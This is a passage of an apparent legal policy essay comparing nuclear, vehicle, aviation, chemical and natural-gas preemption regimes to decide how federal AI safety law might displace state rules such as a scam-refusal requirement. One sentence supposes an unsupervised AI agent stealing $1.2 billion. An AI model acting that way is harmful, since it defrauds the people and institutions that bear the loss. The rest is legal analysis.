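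AI has developed in the opposite order. Private companies built the models, and states had been prosecuting fraud and protecting consumers for generations before the first model existed. California's frontier law has been in force for eleven months. Making the field exclusively federal would therefore take away authority that states are using.

Courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers, their general powers to protect health, safety and welfare, unless that purpose was "clear and manifest". A judge asked to infer from a vague AI statute that only the federal government may regulate the field would probably apply this presumption to a state fraud law.

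The presumption would be weaker for rules about testing frontier models, which states have almost no history of regulating. On this point, the nuclear analogy fits most of SB 53 fairly well but fits the scam law poorly.

### An agency whose decisions mark the boundary

In the nuclear cases, judges could often identify the field reserved for federal regulation from the NRC's decisions. Judge Karas, for example, could see that New York's discharge ban prohibited a disposal method that federal regulators accept. No agency has built a comparable body of decisions about AI.

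Mark and Scher concluded in 2025 that no agency had general authority to restrict the training or release of frontier models. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate AI in medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can regulate it in aircraft. The government's use of export controls against Fable 5 in June 2026 suggests that older powers can sometimes stop a particular model, but they are a poor basis for everyday safety rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models for national security risks, which gives the government some expertise to build on.

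A regulator created by Congress would be slow to start. Ordinarily, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60 days, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. Without an exemption, a statute that barred states from regulating as soon as it passed could leave the field with no working rules for most of a year.

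### Who pays after an accident

Nuclear law also has a federal scheme for compensating victims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of each plant's license holder, which encouraged private investment, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Each plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The industry's total liability is capped at about $16.3 billion per accident (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024).

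AI has no such scheme. If an unsupervised agent stole $1.2 billion, its victims would have to sue, mostly under state law, or hope that their banks covered the losses. If Congress excluded state law from frontier safety without creating a compensation fund, those victims could be worse off than people living near a damaged reactor.

The AI industry is concentrated enough to make a shared fund conceivable, but ten developers would each have to promise nearly $1.6 billion to match what reactor owners together promise for a single accident. They would also argue about which losses counted. A reactor accident happens at a plant with a known owner, while a large fraud might involve one company's model, another company's agent and a bank that ignored the warning signs.

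### Nuclear secrets in a model

The Atomic Energy Act may apply directly to AI where information about nuclear weapons is involved. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the act makes certain information of this kind secret from the moment someone produces it, even using only public sources. It is a crime to communicate such "restricted data" with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States.

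The main precedent is from 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had gathered his information from interviews and public sources. A federal judge still blocked publication with a preliminary injunction, after the government argued that the danger lay in combining concepts nobody had published together. A language model can combine published concepts in the same way.

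Zhang and Henderson distinguish models that a company keeps on its own servers, where it can filter their answers, from models whose published weights would let anyone extract weapons information. With the first kind, perhaps only an answer that revealed such information would be secret. With the second, the weights themselves might be secret, and might have been since training put the information there.

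They also suggest that, because the act has no savings clause, it could preempt state rules on nuclear information, such as parts of the vetoed SB 1047. They overlook the savings clause in section 274(k), but it would give a state little help because the secrecy rules are elsewhere in the act. A state law that required developers to publish detailed results from testing their models on nuclear weapons would be vulnerable to preemption, but a duty to publish a general safety framework should be much safer.

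This federal power is too narrow to settle the wider question. It covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production and use of the materials that power them, but not viruses, malware or scams. At most, the act would assign one item on SB 53's list of weapons to the federal government. The *Progressive* ruling also does not bind other courts, and Mark and Scher expect similar secrecy rules for AI research to face a serious First Amendment challenge.

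### Cars and aircraft

Other federal statutes cover subjects where federal and state concerns overlap much more than in nuclear power. The simplest covers vehicle safety, where the federal government sets standards for cars and the states regulate driving.

Federal vehicle law preempts state standards only where a federal safety standard is in effect for the "same aspect of performance," in which case the state standard must be identical to the federal one (*49 U.S.C. § 30103*). A state may still set stricter standards for vehicles it buys for its own use, and a manufacturer that meets the federal standard can still be liable at common law. States also license drivers and set speed limits.

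This division works for ordinary cars because the driver is separate from the car. A speed limit applies to the driver, so the manufacturer does not have to change the car. An AI agent is a product that acts on its own, so rules about its conduct can also affect its design. A state law forbidding agents to impersonate banks resembles a speed limit, but the developer may have to redesign the agent to comply.

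Congress would also have to decide how broadly to define an "aspect of performance" for AI. If a federal standard covered only refusals to help with biological weapons, a state rule about scams would concern a different aspect. If the standard covered refusals of harmful requests in general, the state rule would probably have to match it.

Aircraft law is also a useful comparison because it combines very detailed federal approval with state lawsuits. Before the FAA certifies the design of a wide-body airliner, the manufacturer might submit 300,000 drawings and complete about 1,600 hours of flight tests. No bill in Congress would require such a close examination of an AI model.

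In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corporation* (2016), the Third Circuit considered whether such approval rules out state-law claims about a defective design. David Sikkelee died in 2005 when his Cessna crashed shortly after takeoff. His widow argued that vibration had loosened screws in a badly designed carburetor, letting fuel leak into the engine. The trial judge rejected her design claims because the FAA had certified the engine.

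The same appeals court had held in 1999 that federal law occupies the field of aviation safety. In that case, passengers hurt by turbulence could sue under state law only if they showed that the airline had broken a federal standard. In *Sikkelee* the court declined to extend the rule to product design. Federal approval did not by itself displace the state's standard of care, though a state claim could still fail if it conflicted with the specifications in the certificate. Aircraft manufacturers had hoped for the opposite result, according to Jones Day's *Deciphering Sikkelee* (2016).

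Under a similar rule for AI, fraud victims could argue that a developer had designed a model carelessly even if a federal agency had approved it. Conflicts might be rarer than in aviation, because a federal approval would be unlikely to specify a model's training as closely as a certificate specifies an engine's parts. But developers could reasonably complain that juries in different states would judge the same model by different standards.

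The case also shows the danger of vague statutes. Jill Sikkelee filed her suit in 2007, and in 2018 a divided panel reversed the trial judge for the second time, this time on conflict preemption, according to Lane Powell's *Third Circuit Again Reverses District Court's Preemption Ruling*. The courts spent those years settling which government's law applied to a carburetor, and companies might release many generations of AI models during a dispute that long.

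### Chemicals

Chemicals resemble general-purpose AI in that one company makes a substance and others put it into paint, furniture or cleaning products, each with different risks. Congress rewrote the preemption rules for chemicals in 2016 with this variety in mind.

Under *15 U.S.C. § 2617* (2020), states generally lose the power to restrict a chemical only after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued a final rule on it or found that it poses no unreasonable risk. Even then, the EPA's action displaces state law only for the "hazards, exposures, risks, and uses" that it covered. If the EPA had considered only a solvent's danger to factory workers, a state could still restrict the solvent in household cleaners.

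The statute deals with several problems that the 2026 AI bills leave open. Preemption begins only when the federal action takes effect, a rule that would answer Brad Carson's complaint that the FRONTIER Act could displace state rules before the federal duties started. States may require reports on a chemical beyond those that federal law requires, and they may keep enforcing restrictions they imposed before April 22, 2016. The statute also leaves state tort law fully intact, and compliance with a federal chemical rule does not decide a lawsuit for either side.

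A state can also apply for a waiver, which the EPA may grant if compelling conditions warrant a stricter restriction, the best available science supports it, and it would neither unduly burden interstate commerce nor cause anyone to violate federal law. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a similar compromise on car pollution. When Congress overrode state emissions rules in 1967, it let only California seek a waiver, and carmakers found they could tolerate two standards but not more. If AI developers could also tolerate two, allowing one state a waiver would preserve some experimentation without producing fifty rules for training.

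One feature of the chemicals law would work badly for AI. Once the EPA defines the scope of its evaluation of a high-priority chemical, states may not adopt new restrictions on that chemical until the agency publishes the evaluation or its deadline passes. States can apply for an exemption, which they receive automatically if the agency does not answer within 110 days. Even so, a pause of several months could cover the whole period in which criminals first learn to use a new model.

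Congress would also have to decide what counts as the same model, because companies keep retraining their models, while a solvent's formula stays the same. If a federal finding applied only to the version the agency had tested, it might expire with the next update. If it applied to every later version, it could block state rules about abilities that nobody had tested. Congress could avoid this problem by tying preemption to a type of safeguard or misuse instead of a named model.

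### Natural gas

The Natural Gas Act divides authority over an industry whose parts constantly affect one another. The federal government regulates interstate transport and wholesale sales of gas, while states regulate production and retail sales. Anything that changes the wholesale price is likely to change retail prices too.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *ONEOK, Inc. v. Learjet, Inc.* (2015), pipeline companies had allegedly reported false information to publishers of gas price indexes that influenced both wholesale and retail prices. Manufacturers, hospitals and other buyers believed they had overpaid, and sued under state antitrust laws. The companies answered that the federal energy regulator already prohibited this kind of manipulation, and that the lawsuits therefore fell within a field that Congress had occupied.

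The pipelines lost 7–2. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a court should consider "the target at which the state law aims". The lawsuits concerned retail prices, which were a state matter, even though the false reports had also raised wholesale prices. The buyers also benefited from relying on antitrust law, which applies to every business. In an earlier case, the Court had rejected a state law that required gas companies to get approval before issuing long-term securities, because the law was aimed at their rates and facilities.

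Breyer conceded that this approach would not produce a clean division, which he called a "Platonic ideal". His example was a state recycling law, which could raise a pipeline's costs and therefore the price of gas, though nobody would say that the state had taken over federal price regulation.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, thought the majority had blurred a firm line. In his view, the act gave the federal regulator power over activities, whatever their effects. If federal officials could regulate false price reports, states could not, even to protect retail customers. He predicted that the majority's approach would be unworkable. Breyer replied that many laws can apply to one activity, and that reporting a price, for example, might also fall under tax or disclosure rules.

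The disagreement about AI safeguards is similar. Refusal training can reduce both small scams and catastrophic ones. Scalia's approach would let only one government regulate it, while Breyer's would let a state regulate it to prevent ordinary fraud. Breyer's approach suits AI better, because so many federal and state concerns depend on what developers do during training. But it relied on a statute that expressly reserved parts of the gas industry to the states, so Congress would need to write a similar reservation for AI.

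### The scam law under the chemicals and gas approaches

Suppose a federal statute gave an agency authority over catastrophic AI risk, and a state required models to refuse to run scams. Whether federal law preempted the state requirement would depend on what the agency had done and which approach Congress had chosen. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that Congress instead occupied the field and that courts applied the *English* test.

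| Situation | Chemicals approach | Gas approach | Nuclear approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency has acted only on biological weapons | The state law stands | It probably stands, because it is aimed at fraud | It is at risk if the required training affects decisions about weapons safeguards |
| The agency has a rule on frauds above $1 billion | It is displaced for those frauds and probably stands for smaller ones | It probably stands unless it conflicts with the federal rule | It is probably displaced |
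| The agency has studied all AI fraud and decided not to require refusals | It is displaced unless the agency grants a waiver | It may fall if a court finds that it obstructs the federal decision | It is probably displaced |
| A victim sues the developer under general fraud law | The suit can go ahead | The suit can probably go ahead | The suit can probably go ahead if courts follow *Silkwood* |

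The chemicals approach is clearest when the agency has considered only biological weapons. A judge could see from the agency's published scope that it did not include fraud, without examining how refusal training works or why the state legislature acted.

It works less well once the agency has acted on frauds above $1 billion. The state would formally keep its rule for smaller scams, but that rule would still affect the safeguard against catastrophic fraud because the same refusal training covers both. That is tolerable if both governments want the model to refuse. A developer might object if the federal rule relied on monitoring and deliberately left the model's training unregulated.

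The chemicals approach also gives the agency considerable power to decide how far its own authority extends. Companies facing a strict state law would have reason to ask for a broad federal evaluation that ended in a weak rule or none. Congress could guard against this by letting the agency displace state law only when it imposes its own safeguard, but then a finding that a product was safe enough would no longer shield its developer from state law.

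Under the gas approach, the state's main difficulty would be that its law singles out AI developers. The antitrust laws in *ONEOK* applied to everyone, as would a general ban on deceptive practices. A law that applies only to frontier developers looks more like the securities rule that the Supreme Court rejected. The state would still have a decent argument, because the Court has also upheld a rule written specifically for gas producers. That rule probably affected wholesale costs, but it aimed to protect producers' rights, which were a state matter. A state could strengthen its case by covering every company that offers an automated service capable of running scams, regardless of model size.

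A test based on a law's target has some of the weaknesses of nuclear law's purpose test, since legislators can describe the target however they like. But a court can look at the law's provisions as well as its preamble. A law that required refusals only for models above 10^26 operations, and reports only on frauds above $1 billion, would be hard to present as ordinary consumer protection. It would be much easier to defend that description of a law that applied to a chatbot impersonating a local bank.

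Under either approach, federal law would override a state law that made a federal safeguard impossible to use. For example, the federal requirement would prevail if the scam training weakened a model's federally required refusals on biological weapons and the developer could find no way to comply with both laws. The developer should have to prove this with tests, because otherwise any company could defeat a state safeguard by claiming that retraining was dangerous.
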